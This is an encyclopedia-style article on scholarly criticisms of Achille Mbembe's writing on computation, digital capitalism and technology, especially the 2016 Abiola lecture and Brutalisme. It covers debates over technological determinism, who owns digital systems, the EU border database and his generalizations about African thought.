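# Criticisms of Achille Mbembe's treatment of computation and technology

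## What Mbembe says about computation, and who has answered him

Achille Mbembe is a Cameroonian historian and philosopher who has taught at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg since 2001. He is best known for his studies of colonial and postcolonial power in Africa, and in 2024 he won the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for scholars in the humanities, social sciences, law and theology. For more than a decade he has also written about digital technology. He argues that computation, joined to capital, is changing what a human being is, and that people everywhere now risk being used as raw material, a treatment that slave traders and colonizers once reserved for Africans.

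Anthropologists, philosophers and other scholars have objected to parts of this. Some think he writes about technology as if it developed by its own force, or says too little about the companies that design and own it. Others find his account of Africa too general, or his view of technology too dark or, in a 2016 lecture, too cheerful. Few reject his work as a whole, and some make their objection in a single paragraph of an admiring review.

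Mbembe's older idea of "necropolitics" comes up repeatedly in these exchanges. The term, also the title of his 2003 essay, is his name for political power that consists in deciding who may live and who must die. The idea supplements Michel Foucault's "biopolitics", power that works by managing the life of a population. Bloom (2021), in *The Biopolitics of Media Currency*, notes that Mbembe was thinking of late colonial occupation, and asks what happens to both ideas once digital media are a source of power and profit.

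### From *Critique of Black Reason* to the Abiola lecture

Mbembe's claims about computation start with *Critique of Black Reason* (2017; first published in French in 2013), a genealogy of Blackness from the Atlantic slave trade to the present. He writes that the slave trade produced "human-merchandise, human-metal, and human-money". In *Metamorphic Humanity*, a review of the book, Nasrin Olla traces how he extends this idea to the present. Under neoliberalism (roughly, the spread of market reasoning into every part of life), people must keep adapting to new devices and putting themselves up for sale, so they too exist somewhere between person and object. Mbembe calls this the "becoming black of the world".

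Digital technology matters to Mbembe's argument because code can convert any experience or event into numbers, and so into market value. Newell and Pype (2021) point out in *Decolonizing the Virtual* that he puts Silicon Valley at the center of neoliberalism for this reason. He adds that capitalism and animism have "finally merged". By animism he means a view of the world in which objects, animals and people share life and force, with no sharp line between subject and object. He is wary of the word, which Europeans long used to dismiss African thought. In the merger, devices take on voices and a kind of life, while people turn into things that can be measured in a market. He writes that this opens the possibility that human beings will become "animate things made up of coded digital data". Olla finds that sentence hyperbolic, but it is about a possibility, and critics who quote it as a description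 of the present would be misreading it.

Even then, Mbembe saw both good and bad in animism. John Drabinski (2013) described two senses in which Mbembe used the term. In one, becoming an object offers some hope of liberation. In the other, a manufactured object carries the trace of the violence behind it. Mbembe's examples were the phone and the computer, whose components come from the exploitation of people and land in the Congo. In remarks quoted by the website Global Social Theory, Mbembe puts the darker view more bluntly, calling capitalism "fundamentally anti-human" and saying that its final aim is to replace our species with one that mixes natural, mineral, machine and digital attributes.

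In 2016 Mbembe gave the Abiola lecture, "Future Knowledges", as a keynote at the annual meeting of the African Studies Association in Washington. The lecture circulated as a video, and much of its last part also appeared in a newspaper article under his name, the Mail & Guardian's *The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects* (2017). He later published a chapter with a title similar to the lecture's, *Future Knowledges and Their Implications for the Decolonisation Project* (2019).

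Mbembe began with the South African students who were demanding that universities "decolonize" what they teach. He said that nobody yet has a theory of what decolonized knowledge would be, and that knowledge itself is changing in the meantime. In his account, the lines between disciplines are blurring, research on the brain and on biology is wearing away the boundary between nature and culture, and a computational way of thinking that serves the market is taking hold. He then turned to Africa and to "afro-computation", his term for the change that mobile phones and digital media are bringing to African life and thought. Bernal (2021), in *Digitality and Decolonization*, quotes his description of it as "a silent techno-computational revolution". In this account, people use the phone to style themselves and to store what they know as well as to talk, and it becomes "a container of lives it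 in turn shapes".

Mbembe gives two reasons why Africans took up the new devices so readily. The first is a long habit of invention and repair, which he illustrates with city workshops where people take discarded materials apart and weld them into new objects. The second is an affinity between the digital and older African ideas about objects, a claim that several critics dispute. He then makes a broader claim about humanity in general, that "software is remaking the human". He means that a new kind of human being is emerging because people are now so entangled with the devices that extend them.

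In the newspaper version, published in the Mail & Guardian, Mbembe also writes that modern movements for emancipation all tried to stop anyone from treating human beings as objects. He wonders what will be left of politics if people start wanting to be objects, or to share objects' attributes. He accuses capitalism of using digital media to turn attention into a commodity and to shape desires.

### The argument of *Brutalisme*

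Mbembe's *Brutalisme* came out in Paris in February 2020, and Steven Corcoran's English translation, *Brutalism*, came out in 2024. The title comes from the architectural style of raw concrete, huge scale and simple repeated elements. Mbembe uses the word for a form of power that treats people and nature as raw material to break, reshape and use up. Speaking to Joseph Confavreux in *Africa: Strength in Reserve for Earth* (2020), he described it as a programme of "reducing all that exists to the category of objects and matter".

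Thibault Tranchant's review of the French edition, *Achille Mbembe, Brutalisme* (2020), gives the clearest short account of the argument. Mbembe starts from three kinds of reason that have become closely interlocked: economic and instrumental, electronic and digital, and neurological and biological. Their interlocking makes what he calls "universal domination" possible. The interview with Confavreux partly explains how they interlock. The production of goods turns into the production of data, and the economy reaches into the nervous system, making it possible to anticipate what people will want and steer what they do.

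Digitization is the technical basis of all this. Social relations move into digital form, and computers handle more and more of them. Mbembe regards this process as inseparable from the growth of capitalism. He calls it a "transcendental jaw" that now draws the map of our world, using "transcendental" in the philosophical sense of a condition that must be in place before anything else can appear.

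Digital reason is Mbembe's name for the way of knowing that goes with this base. It turns the world into data so that someone can extract value from it. He describes it most fully in the third chapter, part of which the *Johannesburg Review of Books* printed as *‘Like knowledge, ignorance is a form of power’*. In his account, machines collect enormous quantities of data, analyze them immediately or later, pick out the correlations that look significant, and interpret these automatically. The field has no limit, since it includes people's intentions, habits and most hidden wishes as well as everything that can be observed from outside. Behind it he sees an old fantasy of "integral knowledge", which nothing escapes. But he argues that the purpose has narrowed. Knowing something now matters only so far as it allows "draining, drilling, and extracting", and knowledge that nobody can sell is treated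 as worthless.

Mbembe does not think the fantasy can simply come true. He describes a world without mystery, then asks whether such a thing is "even actually possible". He also disagrees with big data enthusiasts who believe that statistics can replace theory, because every algorithm rests on a hypothesis about how the world divides up, whether or not its makers state it. He sees no sign that more technology makes people more rational. He thinks credulity and prejudice grow alongside it, and that people can easily love gadgets while hating reason.

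Mbembe argues that if everything can become data, and engineers can edit and build living things, then old distinctions stop working. Tranchant lists the pairs that Mbembe thinks have collapsed, including form and matter, natural and artificial, and means and ends. Mbembe writes of a century moving towards a manufactured nature, and of technology as the destiny of all life. Atreyee Majumder (2024), in *Achille Mbembe. Brutalism*, quotes a plainer version from the English text: "The worlds of matter, machine, and life are henceforth one."

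Mbembe writes that the ultimate project of brutalism is to transform humanity into matter and energy. He does not think this affects everyone equally. Much of the book concerns migrants, and he coins the word "borderization" for their situation. It means the spread of border control beyond the frontier, onto bodies, databases and devices, so that a state also tracks people who might try to cross its border while they are still far from it. Ekotto, in *A Dream of Another World*, highlights his division of humanity between the solvent and the insolvent, and between those who travel and those who can only wander.

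Mbembe promises a "panoramic fresco" and says that the book is not sociology, political economy or history, though he does claim a root in the "socio-ethnographic". He calls brutalism an *image-pensée*, or "thought-image", a single picture against which many situations and actors stand out. The reviewer in Hommes & Libertés' *Notes de lecture* (2020) found this approach difficult because one has to take in the images and the argument together. Tranchant says one could accuse Mbembe of confirmation bias, of picking only the phenomena that suit him, if he mainly wanted to describe the age rather than make readers see it through an image.

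Several replies to the critics depend on this point, which is fair up to a limit. It would be unreasonable to expect a fresco to include a representative sample or a history of particular software firms. But Mbembe also makes plain statements about how data processing works, who profits and what Africans have traditionally believed, and these are true or false whatever the book's genre.

### Repair and a shared Earth

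In *Brutalisme*, Mbembe also argues that because Africa went through colonial brutality first, it is both the laboratory of what is now happening to the planet and a place to look for ways of repairing the damage. He develops this in *The Earthly Community* (2021), an essay taken from a book then in preparation. An English book of the same name came out in 2022, and *La communauté terrestre* came out in Paris in 2023.

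The essay takes for granted that everybody now lives in a computational world that covers the planet. Mbembe says this world will not abolish chance or calamity and will produce calamities of its own. He opposes the wish to master everything with an "ethics of disappropriation", which he finds in old African accounts of the cosmos. In this ethics, people give up the claim to own and dominate, and make room for other beings on whom their own life depends. Repair is then continuous, like upkeep. The "We" he hopes for at the end includes viruses, oceans and machines as well as people, so he does not ask anyone to get rid of computers. In *La communauté terrestre*, the political core of the idea is the right of all human beings to live on an Earth whose soil nobody may finally appropriate.

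### The critics

Critics have answered different texts, and it is easy to mix them up. In March 2021 the journal *African Studies Review* published a forum on Mbembe, which grew out of two conference panels held in Chicago in 2017. Its contributors respond to the 2016 lecture and not to *Brutalisme*. Bernal, for one, wrote her essay in 2018 and 2019, before the book came out. She also mentions that Mbembe had called his text provisional and a "thin sketch", and concedes that she may have been too hard on it. An objection from the forum therefore counts against the later books only where Mbembe repeats the claim in question. The contributors relevant here are:

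- Newell and Pype, anthropologists at the Université libre de Bruxelles and KU Leuven, who edited the forum and wrote its introduction;
- Victoria Bernal, an anthropologist at the University of California who has studied the websites of the Eritrean diaspora;
- Peter Bloom, whose case is the transfer of Ghana's state film company to a Malaysian media firm;
- Peter Geschiere, who has long worked on witchcraft among the Maka of Cameroon;
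- Bahi, who objects above all to how few African thinkers appear in the lecture.

The reviewers of *Brutalisme* wrote separately, over several years:

- Tranchant, of the Cégep Édouard-Montpetit in Quebec, reviewed the French edition for *Philosophiques* in autumn 2020;
- Flavio Dantas Martins (2024), in *Brutalismo*, also worked from the French, for the *Revista de História* of São Paulo;
- Frieda Ekotto reviewed the English translation for *Cultural Critique Online* in 2024;
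- Majumder, of the National Law School of India University, wrote on the translation in *Philosophy in Review* in May 2024;
- Luca Bertocci, in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, writes from Sapienza University in Rome for the journal *Ardeth*, in an issue dated 2024 that went online in January 2026;
- Oliver Coates (2025), in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, covers both *Brutalisme* and *La communauté terrestre*, in French and in English, for the journal *Africa*.

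These and other reviewers mostly offer praise. The publisher's page for *Brutalism* quotes a dozen favourable notices, from *African Affairs* to the *London Review of Books*, though this proves little by itself because publishers choose what they quote. The full reviews are also mostly favourable. Martins calls the book a coherent step in Mbembe's work and credits him with new conceptual tools. Bertocci devotes five paragraphs to explaining and admiring the book and one to his doubts about its treatment of technology. Majumder has no such doubts and calls the arguments "unassailable".

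## Whether technology is treated as a force of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society turns out, whatever people decide. Several of Mbembe's critics object that he writes about software as though nobody had made it, but they do not use the term "technological determinism".

The definition combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that technology follows its own logic, so that each invention leads to the next and no government or company could do much about it. The second is that technology, wherever it comes from, determines what kind of society people live in. For example, a city council might freely choose to build a motorway, which might then determine where people live and shop for the next fifty years. In that case the technology would have large social effects without following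 a logic of its own.

Most people would probably say that technology is a tool that companies, states and armies use for aims they already have. This view contradicts the idea that technology follows its own logic, but not the idea that it determines social outcomes, since people can build something, such as a prison, for that purpose. So if Mbembe can show that someone is using digital technology deliberately, he has answered only the first half of the charge.

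### What his sentences commit him to

Mbembe has written sentences that fit each of these views. The most deterministic is on page 36 of the French edition of *Brutalisme*, where he writes that technology has finally managed to set itself up as the "ontological destiny" of all living things. ("Ontological" means concerning what things are.) Technology is the subject of that sentence, which mentions no person or company. In the interview with Confavreux, he also speaks of "an irreversible escalation of technology" and an acceleration unprecedented in human history.

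The line about destiny can be read more mildly. Tranchant explains it with the word *arraisonnement*, the usual French translation of Martin Heidegger's *Gestell*. Heidegger thought that modern technology is above all a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock to be used, and he denied that this destiny compels anybody. Mbembe comes close to this when he writes that digital reason "views the world as an immense reservoir from which to draw". If that is what he means, the line describes how things now appear to people and doesn't predict where machines will take them, though a reader could hardly tell this from the line alone.

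A passage in the third chapter of *Brutalism* is also less deterministic than it looks. Mbembe writes of machine noises that give technology the features of a "demon endowed with an independent will". He is quoting Friedrich Georg Jünger, a German critic of technology writing in the 1940s, and he presents the description as a picture that struck the imagination of the first critics of the machine age. But he then adds that all these features form the "subsoil" of today's project of total knowledge, so he does not fully distance himself from Jünger.

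Mbembe's wording has varied on whether technology determines society. In the 2016 lecture he said that software was becoming "the engine of society" and that it was remaking the human, though only "to a large extent". In *Brutalism* he writes that silicon technologies now condition people's relation to the world and to each other. Conditioning is weaker than determining, and his doubt that more technology makes people more rational is also at odds with determinism.

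Mbembe also often writes about technology as a tool that people and institutions use to get what they want. He writes that the world digital reason surveys is "mercilessly subject to man's desire for power", and that the most decisive discoveries stay secret or under patent. In the interview he says that capital wants to extend its grip to "atoms, cells and neurons", and that the new forms of domination include rewriting laws to help it do so.

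### Who designs and owns the systems

Bernal makes the objection about technology's makers most directly. Mbembe said in the lecture that knowledge is shrinking to understanding what lies behind people's decisions and their responses to marketing. She agrees, but complains that he leaves out where these ideas come from and who practises them, "as if we all equally share in this new global computational culture". In her view, digital technology is based in particular centres of national power, mainly the United States and China, and in a few giant companies.

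Mbembe had praised knowledge outside institutions for now being unbounded and easy to search. Bernal replies that Google's algorithms determine which results people see, and that these algorithms can carry the cultural assumptions of the coders and of the data they worked with. She also cites Jenna Burrell's ethnography of Ghanaian cybercafes, which calls the customers "invisible users" because distant designers and network administrators made so little allowance for them.

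This was a fair criticism of the lecture, but it works less well against *Brutalism*, where Mbembe points out that every algorithm rests on a hypothesis. Martins adds that the book takes account of big technology companies, global corporations, war machines and the system of states. The footnotes to the third chapter also cite work on data colonialism and a special issue on the norms that algorithms carry. Mbembe accepts Bernal's point in principle but does very little with it. The chapter has no account of whose hypothesis a given algorithm contains or how it got there.

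Newell and Pype find the lecture's idea of software ruling society peculiar, because software, by its dictionary definition, consists of programs that enable a computer to perform particular tasks. If society depends on software, they reason, then users are going along with tasks that designers intended. They still find this picture rather dystopian, so they contrast it with a series of ethnographies of social media that Daniel Miller and his colleagues published in 2016. The series covers eight places, including industrial China, urban Chile and an English village, and its introductory volume is called *How the World Changed Social Media*. The title reverses the usual claim that social media changed the world, because people in each place had adapted the same platforms to local purposes.

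Both points count against determinism, but neither is conclusive. None of the eight places was in Africa, as Newell and Pype note, and users who change what a platform is for do not change who owns it or what it records. The dictionary definition also fits a payroll program better than a system trained on data, where engineers choose the data and the goal but training produces internal rules that nobody wrote. This gives some support to the idea that software can escape its makers' control, although they still decide what to train and where to use it. Mbembe's critics do not discuss this difference, and none of them examines his account of algorithms in technical detail.

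### The Ghanaian film company

Bloom gives the most concrete case. The British set up the Gold Coast Film Unit in 1948. It became the Ghana Film Unit at independence in 1957 and later a state corporation that made, showed and archived films. In 1996 the government transferred a majority of it to a Malaysian media company, Sistem Televisyen Malaysia Berhad, for 1.4 million dollars over fifteen years. The deal led to a film company, GAMA, and to TV3, Ghana's first independent television station.

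The deal was part of a larger transfer of Ghanaian state assets to Malaysian companies. Bloom writes that the Malaysian side took over 70 percent of the equity in this portfolio, and that the Ghanaian state kept 30 percent "and often less". Newell and Pype apply the 70/30 split to the media company itself, which is a more definite claim than Bloom's.

The shift from film to television, which happened in many countries, does not explain why a Malaysian company ended up in control. Bloom points instead to the ties between the two countries' ruling parties, the countries' shared history in the British Empire and the fashion for privatization that began under Margaret Thatcher. Bloom allows that a change of this kind may have been necessary, since the film unit was increasingly defunct and most of the prints on site had already deteriorated. But the new medium did not require anyone to neglect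 the old archive. Former staff were horrified at the destruction of films and records, and some people say that important ones were burned on the company's grounds in 1996 or 1997.

Bloom concludes more generally from this that people have only limited freedom to use mobile phones in their own way if the decision-making, manufacture, ownership and coding are all located elsewhere. He is more critical of technology here than Mbembe was in the lecture, and he bases his criticism on ownership, not on any force in the devices.

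The case is also limited because it concerns television in the 1990s. It shows how one might study the ownership of digital systems, but not what such a study would find. The buyer was Malaysian, which is hard to reconcile with Bernal's statement that a small group of Western elites designs, owns and manages technology, though Bloom says that Malaysia was copying Silicon Valley and that the policy ideas were British and American. Even so, a critic who wants Mbembe to name owners has to be ready to find some who are not Western.

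### Brains and labour

Bernal also sets aside Mbembe's remarks on the brain. She says that neurological questions do not seem pertinent to the lecture's main concerns and lie outside her expertise. She would rather ask how devices make new social and political relationships possible than whether they are producing a new kind of human being. Newell and Pype report that Mbembe's call to take the "neuro-turn" chagrined some of the contributors. Bloom argues that media increasingly address and map the body, but he distinguishes this from the claim that media infiltrate or structure consciousness, which he does not make.

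Bernal is probably right about a lecture on decolonizing universities. In *Brutalisme*, though, Mbembe thinks the economy now makes money by anticipating and steering what people want, and he uses the brain to explain how the steering works. If he dropped the nervous system, he would need another explanation, but a simple one is available. A company can predict purchases from records of past purchases without knowing anything about neurons, and most of what Mbembe says about data extraction would still hold if he said only that.

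Martins instead criticises how *Brutalisme* treats work. He thinks the book moves from Mbembe's older subject, oppression, towards exploitation, and he compares its surplus people with Karl Marx's industrial reserve army, the unemployed whose presence keeps wages down. Martins thinks Mbembe goes further than Marx, because in *Brutalisme* the system uses people up and throws them away. But Mbembe also puts the control of ghettos and the prison at the centre of politics, in the place labour held in the twentieth century. Martins objects that this weakens the book's own metaphor of people as raw material, like coal. He argues that somebody must want the energy from this material, which is people's capacity to work. On this reading, surveillance serves to get work out of people as well as to prevent revolt.

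One possible answer is that capital does need fewer workers than it used to. Okoth's London Review of Books essay on Mbembe, *The Pessimist's Optimist*, reads the book as a warning that much of humanity will become surplus as capitalism stops needing people it can exploit. But the essay also uses the historian Michael Denning's idea of "wageless life", which covers people who live outside regular paid employment, including "microworkers" in refugee camps who do small jobs online. They earn no wage in the usual sense, but companies still profit from them. This example supports Martins more than Mbembe, because the microworkers belong to both the surplus population of *Brutalisme* and the workforce of the digital economy. A theory that leaves out work will tend to miss their place in that workforce.

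### Planned, calculated, and by whom?

Mbembe replies most plainly to the charge of determinism in his interview with Confavreux. After listing the means of the new domination, which include surveillance, competition of each against everyone and the draining of people's critical faculties, he says of brutalism: "It’s not spontaneous – it’s planned and calculated." He says much the same about the architecture from which he took the word, in which people plan and carry out the pouring of concrete.

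This is incompatible with the idea that brutalism is just what technology does when left alone, but it is not a full answer. He says it about domination, and in the same conversation he still calls the escalation of technology irreversible, so he may think that people plan the uses of a process they cannot stop. He also does not say who does the planning. The interview mentions capital, "the powerful" and "some" who want to extend capital without limit, but none of these terms identifies a group that could meet and make plans.

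"Planned" may even be too strong. Phone makers, advertisers, border agencies and armies have different aims, and together they could produce something like brutalism without anybody having intended the whole. In remarks quoted in SenePlus' *Brutalisme de l'Anthropocène*, Mbembe describes brutalism as a close convergence of political reason, new technological logics and violence against bodies, nerves and nature. "Convergence" is a better word because it doesn't imply a planner or a single driving force.

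Martins offers another defence, pointing out that Mbembe draws on the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who saw tools as extensions of the human being. On this view, people change themselves by changing their tools, and technology is not a force outside them. "Software is remaking the human" is then a roundabout way of saying that humans are remaking themselves. Martins argues that if large corporations design the algorithms that now run through these extensions of the body, then regulating digital media is a matter of who controls people's own bodies, emotions and opinions. He concludes that a technical change which people experience as a change in their being is today above all a political change.

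That is a good reading, and it makes the line about ontological destiny much less alarming, but it does not fully answer Bernal's criticism. The word "humans" covers both the people who designed the smartphone and the people who bought it. The phone extends its owner's memory and reach, but also the reach of the company that collects data from it. Judging which matters more in a given case requires looking at design and ownership, as Bernal asked.

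The claim that technology follows its own logic should probably be dropped. A few striking sentences in Mbembe's work support it, but his account of capital and domination contradicts them, and he gives no argument that the escalation is irreversible. The claim that technology determines society holds up only in the weaker form he mostly uses, that technology conditions what people can do. The view of technology as a tool fits his texts best. The last two views combine into a reasonable position, that powerful organizations build systems for their own purposes and other people have to live within them once they are running. This position is not technological determinism. Its real weakness is that Mbembe doesn't trace how organizations build systems to serve their purposes, but only asserts that they do.

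### A test at the border

In *Brutalisme*, Mbembe is most specific about machines when he discusses borderization, or border control that reaches beyond the frontier. Martins quotes a passage that lists digitized databases, drones, satellites, sentinel robots, infrared sensors, biometric checks and smart cards as means of creating a border that is "mobile, portable and omnipresent". Tranchant adds that in this account border control becomes autonomous and the hunting of people replaces the state of exception as the mark of sovereignty.

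Neither reviewer tests this on an actual system, so the following test, which uses the European Union's Entry/Exit System, is not theirs. The system replaces passport stamps with a digital register of people from outside the EU who come for a short stay in any of 29 European countries. The European Commission proposed it in 2016, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed the regulation in November 2017. Border posts began using it in October 2025. It stores a traveller's name, passport details, facial image and the dates and places of entry and exit. It also takes four fingerprints from visitors who do not need a visa. Those who need one have usually given their fingerprints with the application.

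Biometric matching software typically turns a photograph of a face, or a fingerprint, into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. It then scores how similar two templates are. Two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, so somebody has to set a threshold above which the software reports a match. For a given algorithm, an operator who raises the threshold gets fewer false matches, in which the software accepts the wrong person, but more false non-matches, in which it rejects the right one. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

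The number of comparisons the software makes also matters. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. If an officer checks a traveller against the one record that goes with her passport, a false match is very unlikely. If the officer searches for her among 50 million records, the expected number of false matches is 50. A search that large needs a far stricter threshold or a person to review the candidates. And if an algorithm makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, using a single threshold for everyone will spread the errors unequally.

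Borderization explains much of this. The border no longer ends at the passport desk, because the system keeps a record of the traveller throughout her stay. It calculates how many days she has left and lists her as an overstayer if no exit is recorded in time. If the record is wrong, she may have to produce tickets or other proof that she left. Her face and fingerprints now serve as identification alongside her passport. The system also divides travellers by citizenship, since it does not register EU citizens. Mbembe's claim that a border can attach itself to certain bodies and not to others describes this arrangement quite accurately.

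Mbembe's idea of the hunt fits this database less well. Most people in it are tourists, business travellers and family visitors who showed a passport at an official crossing. In Mbembe's terms they are largely the solvent, the people who are free to travel. People who cross the sea in small boats do not go through the same procedure, and the authorities use other databases and patrols for them. The system was applied first to people who could afford the air fare, whereas a reader of *Brutalisme* might expect the most advanced border technology to be used first on the poorest migrants.

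The idea also leaves out nearly everything someone would need to know to change the system. Legislators decided which data to collect and how long to keep them, normally three years, or five if no exit is recorded. They gave travellers a right to see and correct their data, and set conditions for police access. Engineers and officials choose thresholds. None of this happened by itself, and the work ran past the original start date of 2020. Mbembe is right that such a border is planned and calculated. In this case it is easy to identify the planners and the articles of the regulation that a parliament could amend.

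## Generalization, evidence and the appeal to African thought

Borderization is one of the easier ideas in *Brutalisme* to check, because readers can compare it with the systems that border agencies run. Brutalism itself is much harder to check. Martins writes that Mbembe's concepts are vague and do not seem to start from a specific empirical object, such as one prison or one law.

His own review illustrates the problem, because it collects several definitions of brutalism from different pages of the book. They describe it as a way of managing violence that makes social war seem natural, a power that aims to abolish politics altogether, and a planetary war on workers, who end up plundered, burned and thrown away. These definitions overlap, but a case can fit one without fitting the others. A mining company that wears out its workers in a country with free elections and a noisy opposition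 is waging something like a war on workers without abolishing politics. Mbembe doesn't say whether that would count as brutalism.

Martins regards the vagueness as partly a strength because the metaphors let readers add their own meanings. He hopes historians of Latin America will use the concepts to form working hypotheses about slavery and its aftermath. That seems reasonable, provided they then test the hypotheses, because evidence cannot disprove a concept that can be adjusted to fit every case. Martins also reports harsher criticism from the Senegalese novelist Boubacar Boris Diop, who objected to Mbembe's part in organizing a 2021 summit between President Macron and African civil society. Diop found Mbembe's criticisms of French policy in Africa rare and very general, and his language mostly obscure.

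### Images and facts

Tranchant excuses the book from the charge of selective evidence by quoting William Blake's line that what is now proved was once only imagined. But in Blake's line imagining comes before proof, so the book's claims still need to be proved.

Two of Mbembe's factual claims are also too strong. In the interview with Confavreux, he describes a "computational turn", which he defines as the conversion of material production into digital production, and says there is no longer anything human "that does not have a digital double". Bernal points out that phones contain coltan, much of it from African mines. Digital production therefore still depends on people digging up minerals. She also suggests that people with little connectivity, in Africa and elsewhere, may have an advantage in future struggles over data, because digital records have not yet fully captured their lives.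 The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that more than two billion people, including most Africans, did not use the internet. Some of them do have a digital double, since governments and aid agencies take fingerprints from people who have never been online. Still, a theory about turning people into data should distinguish the people the databases cover from those they miss.

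Mbembe also contradicts himself. He tells Confavreux that nothing human now escapes calculation, and later that the human being has an "incalculable, inappropriable dimension" and that much in Africa still escapes calculation. These remarks are consistent if the first describes the goal of capital and the others describe its limits. He probably means this, but he often writes as if the goal had already been reached.

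One reviewer of both *Brutalisme* and *La communauté terrestre* found that some of Mbembe's notes look more like suggestions for further reading than support for his claims. This can make the claims hard to check, which is a small fault in an essay but matters more where he reports what particular peoples believed.

### The argument about African thought

Most of those reports belong to a single argument. In the 2016 lecture, Mbembe said that our devices have created a relationship between humans and other things that "African traditions had long anticipated". Martins finds the same claim in *Brutalisme*, so the forum's objections to it apply to the later book as well. The argument goes roughly like this:

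1. Older African thought did not separate persons from objects, and people added to themselves by taking on properties of animals, plants and tools.
2. Digital technology is joining persons and objects again.
3. African thought therefore anticipated the digital world and can help people everywhere to live in it.

Mbembe's critics have raised doubts about every step, and most of all about the "older African thought" with which it begins.

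### Which Africa, and when?

Tranchant thinks it "not impossible" that Mbembe is inventing an African tradition after the fact, as the opposite of a Western metaphysics of fixed substances. Throughout the book, he finds sweeping descriptions of African thought that readers would hardly accept for any other part of the world. They remind him of ethnophilosophy, the practice of attributing one shared philosophy to a whole people or continent. He traces it to Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary in the Congo, who argued in *Bantu Philosophy* (1945) that for Bantu-speaking peoples, to be is to have force. The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji attacked ethnophilosophy in the 1970s, arguing that philosophy consists of arguments that particular people make and others dispute, so the people of a continent cannot have a philosophy without knowing it.

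Mbembe's account does resemble Tempels's. Mbembe also describes objects as stores of "energy, vitality and virtuality", and in the lecture he said it was as if the internet were speaking directly to an "archaic unconscious". Tempels wanted to help Europeans civilize Africans, whereas Mbembe wants to use African ideas to criticize modern Europe. Mbembe's purpose is better, but that doesn't make his generalization about African thought more accurate.

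Geschiere (2021), in *Dazzled by New Media*, tests the generalization against two neighbouring regions. In the lecture, Mbembe relied on Jane Guyer, an anthropologist of equatorial Africa, for the idea that knowledge in precolonial Africa was open and that no small group of experts controlled it. Geschiere finds this idea very illuminating for the forest societies of West Central Africa, the source of Guyer's main examples, where ambitious "big men" combined local forms of prestige with the new opportunities that European trade brought in the nineteenth century. He finds it less helpful for the Bamileke chieftaincies of western Cameroon, a few hundred miles away, where strictly controlled secret knowledge still supports the chiefs and the hierarchy around their courts.

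He expects the reply that an anthropologist can always find some obscure group to spoil a generalization, a habit his colleague Mary Douglas mocked as "Bongo-Bongoism". He answers that many African societies, including precolonial ones, tried to control what people could know. He also worries about "culturalism", by which he means treating culture as a given with no history. In his experience, it can turn well-meant ideas into a dangerous kind of identity politics.

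Mbembe uses the word "plasticity" both for the openness of African knowledge and for the lack of a separation between persons and objects. The Bamileke case shows that African knowledge was not always open, but it is not evidence against the second idea. A chief could lock objects away precisely because he firmly believed in their power.

Some of his sources are also doubtful. In *La communauté terrestre* his account of the Dogon, a people of central Mali, relies on colonial-era ethnography, and the reviewer of both books thinks he risks ignoring later scholars' criticisms of it. In 1948 the French anthropologist Marcel Griaule published an elaborate Dogon cosmology based on his conversations in 1946 with one blind hunter, Ogotemmêli. The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek later did his own fieldwork among the Dogon and reported in 1991 that the people he knew did not recognize this cosmology.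 Griaule and Ogotemmêli may have worked out some of what passes for ancient Dogon thought during their conversations.

The same reviewer objects that Mbembe treats the fiction of Amos Tutuola, a Yoruba novelist from Nigeria, as representative of African myth in general. Tutuola was a Christian who wrote in English in the mid-twentieth century and freely reworked Yoruba tales, so his novels are weak evidence for what people believed in Mali or Mozambique. His image of a person made of borrowed things helps explain his appeal to Mbembe. In *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), a handsome "complete gentleman" turns out to have rented most of his body, and he returns the parts one by one until he is only a skull.

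Mbembe writes of "ancient archives" and "the ancient Dogon" without saying whether he means the twelfth century or the 1880s. Newell and Pype are similarly uneasy about "precolonial" in the lecture, because it suggests a pure African culture, when Africans had been in contact with the rest of the world for hundreds of years and had formed many of their traditions that way. They think that Mbembe actually has mixture and contact in mind, and that the word undermines his point. Bernal, less generously, takes him to mean "some fundamental Africanness unspoiled by Western intervention".

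Newell and Pype are probably closer to the truth. Abadie and Metende (2024) explain in *Achille Mbembe* that Mbembe firmly rejects the idea of an African essence that decolonization should recover, and that he criticizes African talk of fraternity, community and living tradition when there is nothing material behind it. He has also attacked the colonial image of Africa as timeless, and in a note in *La communauté terrestre* he warns against generalizing about beliefs from particular scholarly descriptions. He therefore knows the danger of generalizing as well as his critics do, which makes it harder to excuse his writing about "ancient Africans" without saying when they lived.

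### Africa as a sign

One could defend Mbembe by saying that he isn't really describing Africa, which is how Majumder reads him in *Achille Mbembe. Brutalism*. She disagrees with the political philosopher Michael Hardt, whose back-cover endorsement says the book focuses attention on the African continent. In her view, Africa is a sign and a "historical residue" that helps Mbembe theorize about the whole planet, and his being Cameroonian has no bearing on the power of his theory.

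If she is right, what the Dogon believed matters much less, because a sign doesn't have to be accurate. But African traditions can only have anticipated these ideas if real people held them at some place and time. Majumder herself quotes a passage in which Mbembe states, as a plain report of what people thought, that in "ancient African thinking" the human person is "a compound of multiple living entities".

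Tranchant adds that a fluid view of persons doesn't automatically lead to any particular politics. His example is the Kurukan Fuga charter, which some people present as a specifically African path to human rights. West African griots, who are hereditary singers and historians, trace it to an assembly of the Mali Empire in the thirteenth century. The charter sorts society into ranks, including freeborn warriors, craft groups and slaves, which he finds hard to reconcile with the fluid ideas it supposedly rests on. Its dating is a problem, because the version people usually quote was put together by griots and scholars at a workshop in Guinea in 1998. The logical point holds whatever the date, because someone can believe that persons and things flow into each other and still own slaves.

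### The missing African authors

In the subtitle of *Future Knowledges* (2021), a commentary named after the lecture, Bahi asks whether this is a futuristic African utopia without African researchers. Newell and Pype agree that African thinkers are largely missing from the lecture, and they list six people who had already written on decolonizing intellectual life, including Archie Mafeje, Amina Mama, Mahmood Mamdani and Francis Nyamnjoh. They admit that many of the forum's own commentaries have the same fault. They delayed publication to invite more scholars based in Africa, but most of their requests were unsuccessful.

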